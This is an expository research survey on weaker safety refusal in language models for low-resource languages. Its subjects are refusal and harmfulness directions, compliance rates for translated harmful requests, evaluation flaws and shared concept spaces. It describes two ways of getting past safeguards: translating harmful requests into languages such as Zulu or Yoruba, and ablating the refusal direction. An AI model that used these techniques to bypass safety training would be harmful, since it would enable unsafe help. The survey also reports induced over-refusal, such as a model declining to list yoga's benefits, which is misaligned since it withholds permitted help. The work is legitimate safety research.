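# Weaker alignment of refusal and harmfulness directions in low-resource languages, and its consequences for safety

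## What is a concept direction, and what counts as a low-resource language?

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before release, developers train the chat versions further to carry out ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Most of this safety training happens in English, as Oppong, Sahil and colleagues note in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). It carries over unevenly to other languages, and least well to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A model that refuses a request in English to write slander may comply if the same request is in Tajik.

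Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured how common this is in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model received one set of harmful requests in English and in machine translation, and WildGuard, an automatic classifier, sorted its replies into refusals and the rest. The compliance rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, was 4.9% in English and 92.0% in Tajik. Since the requests were the same, at least 87 in every 100 must have met with a refusal in English and an answer in Tajik. (A reply that neither refuses nor helps still counts as compliance on this scoring.)

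Two different faults could produce that figure. The model may fail to detect that a request in Tajik is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, point out that we cannot tell these faults apart from the replies alone. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while it reads a request, to find out whether a harmful request in Tajik produces the same internal signal as its English original and, if it does, why the model doesn't refuse.

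### Activations and the residual stream

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

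x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the tokens before it)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the first token of its reply. Each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the tokens at the very end can hold information about the whole request, which is why most of the studies read activations there.

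Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space of numbers. Moving an activation along a concept's direction strengthens the concept, and moving it the opposite way weakens it. Earlier work found such concept directions for truth, sentiment and humour, among others. Finding one requires access to the activations, which in practice means using open models. The multilingual studies mostly use models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Aziz and colleagues warn that the largest commercial systems may work differently.

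### Difference in means, ablation and addition

The idea that refusal has a direction of its own comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their method needs only two sets of prompts, 128 harmful and 128 harmless, and some subtraction:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Features that the two sets share, such as the language or the chat format, cancel out, which leaves only the average differences between them. If the harmful prompts also tend to be longer, or to use a different kind of sentence, the vector r includes that difference too. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) guards against this with 385 matched pairs, in which the harmless prompt keeps the length and sentence structure of the harmful one.

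Suppose an activation held two numbers instead of thousands, and that harmful prompts averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 4). The difference in means is then (4, −3), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.8, −0.6). To find where a new prompt falls along this direction, we multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in r̂ and add the results. A prompt at (5, 5) gets 4 − 3 = 1, which lies between the harmless average of −1.6 and the harmful average of 3.4. Aziz and colleagues call this projection the harmfulness score.

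A direction that sorts prompts in this way might still play no part in what the model does, and two interventions test for that. Ablation removes the direction from the activations:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the toy case, (5, 5) becomes (4.2, 5.6), whose score is zero. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token so that the model can never represent the direction. Addition does the reverse, setting x′ to x + r, or to x plus some multiple of r. In the toy case, adding r changes (5, 5) to (9, 2) and raises the score from 1 to 6. Arditi and colleagues add r only at the layer it came from, but at every token.

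Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They conclude that this one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

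Describing refusal as a single direction slightly overstates the case. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals due to safety, a missing capability or an unclear request. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusal even of harmless requests. One direction is therefore still a workable simplification for harmful requests.

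The subtraction in the 2024 method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, regardless of how the model responds. It produces many candidate vectors, one for each layer at each of several token positions, and Arditi and colleagues keep the one that best switches refusal off and on. The "refusal direction" is therefore a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, selected for its effect on refusal.

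### Harmfulness and refusal as two concepts

In a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harmfulness and refusal nearly always coincide. To separate them, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template. The template is text that the software wraps around each request, including markers after the user's last word that close the user's turn and open the model's. At both positions the model can draw on the entire request, but the two turned out to play different roles. When Zhao and colleagues left off the closing markers, Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%. Refusal rates for Llama 2 and Qwen2 also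 dropped, though less.

Next they looked at which prompts had similar activations. At the last token of the request, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model would accept a harmful one or refuse a harmless one. At the last token of the template, they grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later.

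Resemblance is weak evidence about causes, so they also took a direction from each place and added it to the activations. Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced a refusal rate of 94% at its best layer and the refusal direction produced 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. To separate the two effects, they appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that a model that perceived more harm should agree rather than decline. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer as "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model decline without changing its judgement of harm. This is the best evidence so far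 that the concepts are distinct, though it comes from English benchmarks and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Most multilingual studies do not separate the refusal direction from the harmfulness direction. They compute one difference in means near the end of the template and name it according to their research question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, call it a refusal direction, as does Ivanova, who repeats their procedure. Aziz and colleagues build nearly the same vector but call it a harmfulness direction.

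| Study | Contrast | Where in the prompt | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful minus harmless | template tokens after the request | refusal direction |
| Wang and colleagues | harmful minus harmless, without harmful prompts that score low on refusal | template tokens after the request | refusal direction |
| Ivanova | as in Wang and colleagues | template tokens after the request | refusal direction |
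| Aziz and colleagues | harmful minus harmless | final token | harmfulness direction |
| Oppong and colleagues | unsafe minus safe | final token | refusal direction in English, harmful displacement in other languages |
| Ifebi and colleagues | refused minus answered | last template token | refusal direction |
| Zhao and colleagues | harmful minus harmless | last token of the request | harmfulness direction |
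| Zhao and colleagues | refused minus accepted | last template token | refusal direction |

The safest way to define harmfulness and refusal directions is by their function. A harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing a refusal direction makes the model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse. One vector can meet both definitions. The vector used by Aziz and colleagues does, because it separates prompts by harm and they chose the layer at which ablating it cut refusals most.

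For low-resource languages, the result could depend on where in the prompt the direction is measured. A model might register the harm in Yoruba requests at their last word and then answer them anyway. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the model's representations of these requests will resemble those of harmless ones by the end of the template, because it is about to answer them all. The difference in means at that point will be small. Someone who reads it as a measure of harmfulness will conclude that the model hardly notices harm in Yoruba, when the difference may be small because the model isn't refusing. Wang and colleagues see the problem and describe their analysis as "downstream" of the recognition of harm.

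### Four measures

Researchers mostly use four measures to compare concept directions, or clouds of harmful and harmless activations, across languages.

Cosine similarity compares two directions by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't measure the vectors' lengths, and so doesn't measure how strong a signal is. For example, Oppong and colleagues found that the Swahili direction in Llama has a cosine of 0.46 with the English one, but projecting it onto the English direction recovers only 27% of the English length. Together, these figures imply that the Swahili vector is about 0.6 times as long as the English one. A low cosine also doesn't prove that two directions have different effects. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions of Zhao and colleagues have an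 average cosine of about 0.1, yet both can elicit a refusal.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are high enough to trigger a refusal. If harmful prompts score 3, 4 and 5 and harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, the AUC is 1. Subtracting 3 from every score leaves the AUC at 1, but a model that refuses prompts scoring 2.5 or above would now refuse none of them. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where prompts in low-resource languages stayed well ordered while their harmfulness scores fell.

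The source of the scores also matters. Aziz and colleagues score every language along one direction taken from ten high-resource languages, while Ifebi and colleagues train a new probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, for each language. A high AUC from such a probe means that the activations contain the information, but not that it lies along the same direction as in English or that the model uses it.

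The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how compact and well separated two groups of points are. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the rest of its own group and b its mean distance to the other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the average over all points ranges from −1 to 1. The silhouette score does not measure whether the model acts on the separation. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had a score of 0.317 in Yoruba and 0.218 in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that are tightly packed but poorly separated from the harmless ones.

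The last measure, the first principal angle, is for cases where a single direction seems too narrow to represent a concept. Ifebi and colleagues represent harmfulness as a subspace, the set of all vectors one can make by scaling and adding a few basic directions. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. It is 0° if the subspaces share a direction and 90° if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. The angle doesn't measure how strongly prompts activate either subspace, and there is no known angle at which refusal breaks down. Even between English and other high-resource languages, where the models mostly refuse, Ifebi and colleagues measured angles of 40 to 65°.

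### What counts as low-resource

Ideally, a language would be classified by how much of a given model's training text is in that language. Developers rarely publish those figures, so researchers use proxies. Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many training sets are drawn, though they acknowledge that this measure is coarse. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Their low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

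Ivanova uses a scale from Joshi and colleagues (2020), which sorts languages into classes from 0, the least resourced, to 5. The table shows that a language's class has little to do with its number of native speakers. The last column gives the Common Crawl band for each language that Aziz and colleagues include.

| Language | Native speakers | Class (0 to 5) | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
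| English | 380 million | 5 | above 1% |
| Polish | 40 million | 4 | above 1% |
| Thai | 20.7 million | 3 | 0.1 to 1% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | not in the study |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | below 0.1% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | not in the study |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | not in the study |

Yoruba has about nine times as many speakers as Belarusian but is one class lower. It also has more speakers than Polish, which is two classes above Yoruba. Ivanova attributes Yoruba's position mainly to a lack of computational tools, and Tajik's to a lack of both tools and data. The Tajik National Corpus holds some 58 million words, very little by the standards of language models. Neither scale accounts for how closely languages are related. Belarusian is close enough to Russian for Russian speakers to check translations into it, and a model trained on a lot of Russian may well benefit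 from the same closeness. Bashkir, a Turkic language, shares mostly loanwords with Russian.

Studies also apply the label differently. Wang and colleagues list Polish, Thai and Yoruba together as mid- and low-resource languages, but Aziz and colleagues treat Polish as high-resource. Aziz and colleagues put Swahili in their low-resource group, while Ifebi and colleagues put it in a "mid-low" group with Turkish and Hindi. Ivanova treats Belarusian as lower-resourced than Thai, although both are in class 3. A result about "low-resource languages" is therefore about the languages that study tested, and two studies may disagree because they put different languages in the group.

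Resource level is a property of the language and doesn't directly show whether a particular model is safe in it. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and they flag compliance rates above 10%. One model can exceed that threshold in a language where another doesn't. In Korean, which is medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 29.2% of harmful requests and Gemma-2-9B with 7.9%.

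## How much more often do models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages?

In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave on-topic help with 1% of harmful requests in English and 53% of the same requests translated into Zulu. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) measured this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* by putting 520 requests through Google Translate, sending them to GPT-4, and labelling the replies by hand after translating them back. The paper's often-quoted figure of 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who keeps trying languages until one works.

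At about the same time, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. The team found harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026).

Ratios of low-resource to English compliance rates are hard to compare between models because they depend heavily on how rarely each model complies in English. GPT-4 complied with harmful requests in Zulu 55 times as often as in English, but only because its English rate was so close to zero. Differences in percentage points are less sensitive to small changes in the English rate.

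### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to three open models in 14 languages. They translated the replies back into English and identified refusals with WildGuard, the classifier used in Ivanova's study. In English, the compliance rate was 1.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4% for Gemma-2-9B. In Yoruba, the rates were 82.9%, 74.0% and 56.6%. In every other language, the rate was at most 30% for all three models and below 8% for Gemma. Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, so we cannot tell from these results whether models are unsafe in low-resource languages in general or whether Yoruba is unusual.

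Aziz and colleagues extended the same prompts to 23 languages, six of them low-resource, and added 500 harmless requests in each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each untranslated reply as a refusal or not. Averaged over the same three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Most of the drop was between the medium- and low-resource groups.

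The harmless requests test whether refusals depend on harm. The models refused 9.8% of them in low-resource languages, compared with 1% in high-resource languages. Selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, therefore falls further than the refusal rate on harmful requests, from about 87 points in high-resource languages to 77 and then 34 in low-resource ones. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

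| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
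| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |

Qwen refuses harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in the other low-resource languages, but it refuses harmless Yoruba requests almost as often, so its refusals there have little to do with harm. In Amharic, it refuses harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

The choice of model matters about as much as the language. Gemma is nearly as selective in Swahili as in high-resource languages, while Qwen answers more than three quarters of the same harmful requests in Swahili. Llama refuses only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, which is a lower rate than Gemma's in five of the six low-resource languages.

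Ifebi and colleagues report a sharp drop in refusals between the second and third of their four resource tiers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages. The second tier contains Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese, and the third contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. Between these tiers, the share they classify as "refuse" drops from 75% to 31% for both Llama and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen.

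These percentages are probably shares of language-version combinations, not of requests. Minionese contains each request in plain translation and in three versions with altered text, so a tier of four languages has 16 combinations. Five of 16 is 31%, 12 is 75% and 14 is 88%, and the percentages for the other tiers also correspond to whole numbers of combinations. If so, the break means that the model mostly refuses in fewer of a tier's combinations, three quarters of which use altered text.

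Results for plain translation are less consistent. Llama's average compliance rate rises from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% across the bottom two, but rates vary widely within the third tier. Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests in Swahili and Aya with 95%, whereas Llama complied with only 15% in Hindi. One figure for the lowest tier is also hard to reconcile with the rest. Ifebi and colleagues classify 95% of Aya's results there as "comply", yet its average compliance rate in plain translation is about 35%, and in one of the altered versions it is near zero for both Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. Both studies show a steep drop in refusals among less-resourced languages, but there is little reason to put a boundary at any particular tier.

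### Commercial models and untested languages

Larger commercial models may have seen more text in each language than these small open ones and had more safety training. The companies that run them can also screen requests and replies with separate filters. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that simply translating a single request was mostly ineffective against seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used only 47 prompts in four African languages, and the developers have since released newer models, so the result is a sign of improvement since 2023 but doesn't measure current systems.

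Many languages are missing from this work. Lemofouet and colleagues note that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than those of other regions. The studies by Yong, Wang, Aziz, Ifebi and their colleagues together cover Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Amharic, but none tests Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in West Africa. The review cites Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that a model responding in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Even if a benchmark of translated English requests included Hausa, it would probably not contain this case, because recognizing the danger requires local knowledge.

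### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Yong and colleagues gave such replies a third label, "unclear", whereas the open-model studies count them as compliance. The table gives percentages of the 520 requests to GPT-4.

| Language | On-topic help | Unclear | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 11.7 | 45.2 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 66.5 | 4.6 |
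| Guaraní | 16.0 | 65.8 | 18.3 |

GPT-4 helped with 29% of harmful requests in Hmong and 16% in Guaraní. Counting every reply except a refusal as compliance would raise those rates to 95% and 82%, because it would include unclear replies. In many of these, GPT-4 repeated phrases, translated the request instead of answering it, or explained what a computer virus was without giving instructions. In others it misread the request, for example by taking "script" to mean the script of a play.

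Aziz and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to count garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. They don't report how many such replies there were, so a low refusal rate doesn't show how often a model answered harmful requests. Comparing it with the rate on harmless requests doesn't help, because garbled replies to those count as non-refusals too. A model that produced only nonsense in Amharic would have a refusal rate of zero on both kinds of request, close to Qwen's 4.4% and 5.4%.

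Ifebi and colleagues tried to remove incoherent replies with a filter that excluded any reply in neither English nor the language of the request. The filter identified languages with langdetect, an open-source program that recognises 55 languages by default. These include Swahili but none of the five languages in the lowest tier (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese). Langdetect would therefore mislabel even a coherent reply in Yoruba, and the filter would discard it unless the label was English. Yet Ifebi and colleagues report that nearly all replies passed in every condition. Either the models answered these requests mostly in English, or langdetect mislabelled the replies as English, or the filter did not work as they describe. The filter also checks only the language, length and encoding of a reply, so fluent English unrelated to the request would pass.

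The open models may be too weak in these languages to give much harmful help. Aziz and colleagues tested them on Global-MMLU, a translated exam with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. In Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, Qwen scored between 26% and 28%, Gemma between 23% and 29%, and Llama between 25% and 35%. Llama scored 68.5% on the original English exam when Wang and colleagues tested it.

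A model can score poorly on an exam in a language and still understand requests in it. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones, which would be impossible if it could not tell what they were about. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, studied 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters and warn that automatic judges can miss harmful content in repetitive or disordered text that a person would recognise. Discarding every incoherent reply would therefore undercount harmful replies.

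### Disagreement between judges

Wang et al. and Aziz et al. tested the same three models on the same Yoruba test set, so their results should agree. The table gives compliance rates, counting every non-refusal as compliance.

| Model | English, Aziz and colleagues | English, Wang and colleagues | Yoruba, Aziz and colleagues | Yoruba, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 1.9% | 79.2% | 82.9% |
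| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% | 9.6% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 56.6% |

For Gemma, the gap between English and Yoruba is 56 points in one study and 31 in the other. The results most likely differ because WildGuard judged English back-translations, while GPT-4o-mini judged the original Yoruba. Translation can turn a muddled reply into fluent English, or lose the phrase that made it a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues, who also used WildGuard on back-translations, acknowledge that this may bias their results for the lowest tier. The studies may also have cut off replies at different lengths. Aziz and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens, so they could have missed a refusal or a harmful answer that came later.

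Judges can disagree about the same replies. When Aziz and colleagues ran two other classifiers on their saved outputs, Llama's refusal rate on harmful Korean requests was 50.5% according to GPT-4o-mini, 57.5% according to Qwen3Guard and 95.6% according to PolyGuard. Part of the difference may come from replies that decline and then help anyway, which GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count as non-refusals. PolyGuard doesn't support any of the six low-resource languages, so it is unknown whether its results would differ as much in those languages.

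To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, Aziz and colleagues had annotators label 600 replies, 100 in each low-resource language. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of the replies, and agreement was lowest in Burmese, at 88%. GPT-4o-mini labeled 146 replies as refusals and the annotators labeled 127, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than the published ones. However, the annotators also saw machine translations of the replies, so they may have made some of the same translation-related errors as GPT-4o-mini. The audit covered only low-resource languages, so we cannot use it to correct the difference between high- and low-resource languages.

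### Translation of the requests

If Google Translate loses the harmful part of a request, answering it is harmless but still counts as compliance. Both groups checked for such errors by translating the requests back into English and scoring how close they were in meaning to the originals, with 100 as a perfect match. Wang and colleagues' lowest scores were 72.4 for Yoruba and 81.6 for Thai. Aziz and colleagues got 91.8 for harmful requests in Yoruba and 90.3 in Thai. Scores evidently can't be compared between the two studies, but comparisons within Aziz and colleagues' study are informative.

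Harmful requests in Thai scored lower for preserved meaning than those in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Sinhala or Yoruba, yet the models refused 71% to 93% of the Thai requests. Sinhala scored slightly higher than Polish (94.5 against 93.7), but the models refused only 41% to 67% of harmful requests in Sinhala, compared with 81% to 95% in Polish. Loss of meaning, as measured by these scores, therefore explains little of the gap in refusals. Aziz and colleagues point out that the scores don't measure whether a translation sounds natural. A translation program may also recover the meaning of its own awkward phrasing more easily than another reader would.

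Prompts that native speakers have written or corrected avoid much of this problem. Aziz and colleagues used IndoSafety, a benchmark of such prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful ones, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. These rates are lower than any of the models' averages on machine-translated requests in low-resource languages. We can't use them to estimate the gap, because IndoSafety includes subtler harms, such as misleading information and leaks of private data, and has no matching English set. But they show that refusal can be rare even when the prompts aren't crudely machine-translated.

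### The gap after these corrections

The gap in refusals remains despite all of this. If we use Qwen3Guard's labels instead of GPT-4o-mini's, measured refusal of harmful requests rises by about 3 points in high-resource languages and 2 points in the four low-resource languages that Qwen3Guard supports, so the gap barely changes. Its labels also give higher refusal rates for harmless requests in those four languages, by 12 points for Qwen, 3 for Gemma and 6 for Llama, so selectivity there may be even lower than it first appeared. Refusal of harmful requests is lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones by about 24 points for Gemma, 51 for Llama and 57 for Qwen. The exact rate in any one language is much less certain, as the results for Gemma in Yoruba show.

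It is harder to tell whether users actually get more harmful help. Yong and colleagues found that when GPT-4 didn't refuse a request in a low-resource language, its replies gave on-topic help between 20% (Guaraní) and 79% (Scottish Gaelic) of the time. Aziz and colleagues tested three models, which failed to refuse 56% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and 12% in high-resource languages. If the same range applied to these models, they would have helped with between 11% and 44% of the low-resource requests, so the gap in actual help could be almost nothing or more than 30 points. This is only a rough calculation because it applies GPT-4's rates to other models that are probably weaker.

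The uncertainty also affects what researchers can learn from a model's activations. A model that gives a garbled answer to a request in Amharic may not have recognised the request as harmful, or it may have hardly understood it. Both count as compliance in these studies, even though only a model that understands the request could be expected to recognise the harm.

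## Are low-resource languages represented farther from the shared concept space, and why?

A model trained mostly on English could handle other languages in two ways. It could learn separate concepts for each language, in which case what it learned about poison from English text would not help it understand the Swahili word for poison. Or it could convert every language into a common internal form, so that what it learned from English would also help with Swahili, provided the conversion worked. Researchers call this common form a shared concept space, a part of the model's internal representation where the same meaning has nearly the same encoding in every language. If models have such a space, they may mishandle a request in a low-resource language simply because they fail to convert its meaning into that space.

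### Evidence that languages share concepts

An early sign came from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama 2. The logit lens takes the model's final step, which converts an activation into token probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers. This gives a rough idea of what the model would have produced had it stopped there. On simple tasks such as translating a word, Llama 2's middle layers tended to produce the English word, even when neither the input nor the output was in English. The word in the target language appeared only near the final layer.

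Llama 2 might therefore translate everything into English, or it might work with concepts that English words happen to fit best. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) supports the second explanation. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, trained on a more even mix of languages, leaned towards neither. Yet in all of these models, the activations for an English sentence were more similar to those for its Chinese translation than to those for an unrelated Chinese sentence, most clearly in the middle layers.

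Similar activations could still be a side effect that the model makes no use of. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and watching how the output changes. They worked with Llama 2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. With "book" and "lemon" as the example, the experiment went as follows:

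1. They wrote a prompt with five French words and their Chinese translations, followed by the French word for "lemon". Left alone, the model should answer with the Chinese word for "lemon".
2. They wrote five more prompts that ask for a translation of "book", each between a different pair of languages, such as German to Italian or Russian to Korean.
3. They ran the model on these five prompts, recorded the activation at the last token of the word for "book" in each, and averaged the five.
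4. They ran the French prompt again, but at the last token of "lemon" they replaced the activation with the average, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones.

If the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book". Starting at a later layer had little effect, because the model had already passed the concept to the end of the prompt.

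The averaging is what makes this a test of shared concepts. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

activation for "book" in German = z(book) + z(German)

The average over five languages is then z(book) plus a mix of the five language parts, so the concept is preserved. If each language had its own version of "book", averaging would mix five different versions, and the model should translate worse. It actually translated better than with an activation from a single language. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other models, including Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. They caution that they used only very simple concepts. Whether a request is harmful is a much more complex question than whether a word means "book".

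Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for grammar, which is more abstract, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. For each language and grammatical concept, such as the plural, they trained a probe to detect the concept and found the 32 features that influenced the probe most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. In Llama 3 8B, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, so a small number of features accounted for most of the drop.

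*Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarizes later work as also describing shared middle layers between more language-specific ones. But most of this evidence comes from languages with plenty of text. Wu and colleagues compared English with Chinese, and Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya 23 was built for, which include none of the six that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource. These results therefore don't show whether models also share concepts between high-resource languages and low-resource ones such as Yoruba.

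### How far away are low-resource languages?

The cosine similarity between activations for translated sentences can be a misleading measure of a language's distance from English, because in some languages even unrelated sentences have activations very similar to the English ones. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether activations can identify a sentence's translation among 100 candidates. A pair counts as aligned only if its two sentences are more similar to each other than either is to any non-matching sentence in the other language, and the MEXA score is the share of pairs that are aligned. The invented similarities below illustrate this with three sentences.

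| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The first and third pairs pass. The second fails because Swahili 2 is closer to English 3 than to its translation, English 2, so the score is 0.67. With 100 sentences, random activations would score about 0.005.

Kargaran and colleagues applied this to pretrained models before any chat or safety training. They took each language's score at its best layer and averaged the scores over 116 languages, which gave 0.25 for Llama 2 7B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.72 for Gemma 2 9B (whose chat version has the smallest gap in refusals) and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B. Newer and larger models thus bring more languages close to English. In a sample of 20 languages and scripts, low-resource ones scored lower than high-resource ones in both Llama 1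 and Llama 3.1. A map of Llama 3.1's activations at layer 13 showed most languages mixed together, while the very low-resource ones formed separate clusters. Both results show that low-resource languages lie farther from the shared space, but the scores are the better evidence because flattening thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional map can exaggerate such clusters.

A low score can mean that the model doesn't understand the sentences, or that it understands them but encodes them somewhere else. Poor understanding is probably the more common reason, because MEXA scores have an average correlation of 0.90 with results on reading and knowledge tests in the same languages. We can draw only limited conclusions about safety from this, because the main test sentences are neutral text from Wikimedia sites and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A language can also be distant for good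 reasons. Pulling languages closer together can make a model lose language- and culture-specific information, according to the summary of later work mentioned above, and this would include local knowledge like that missing in the Hausa case.

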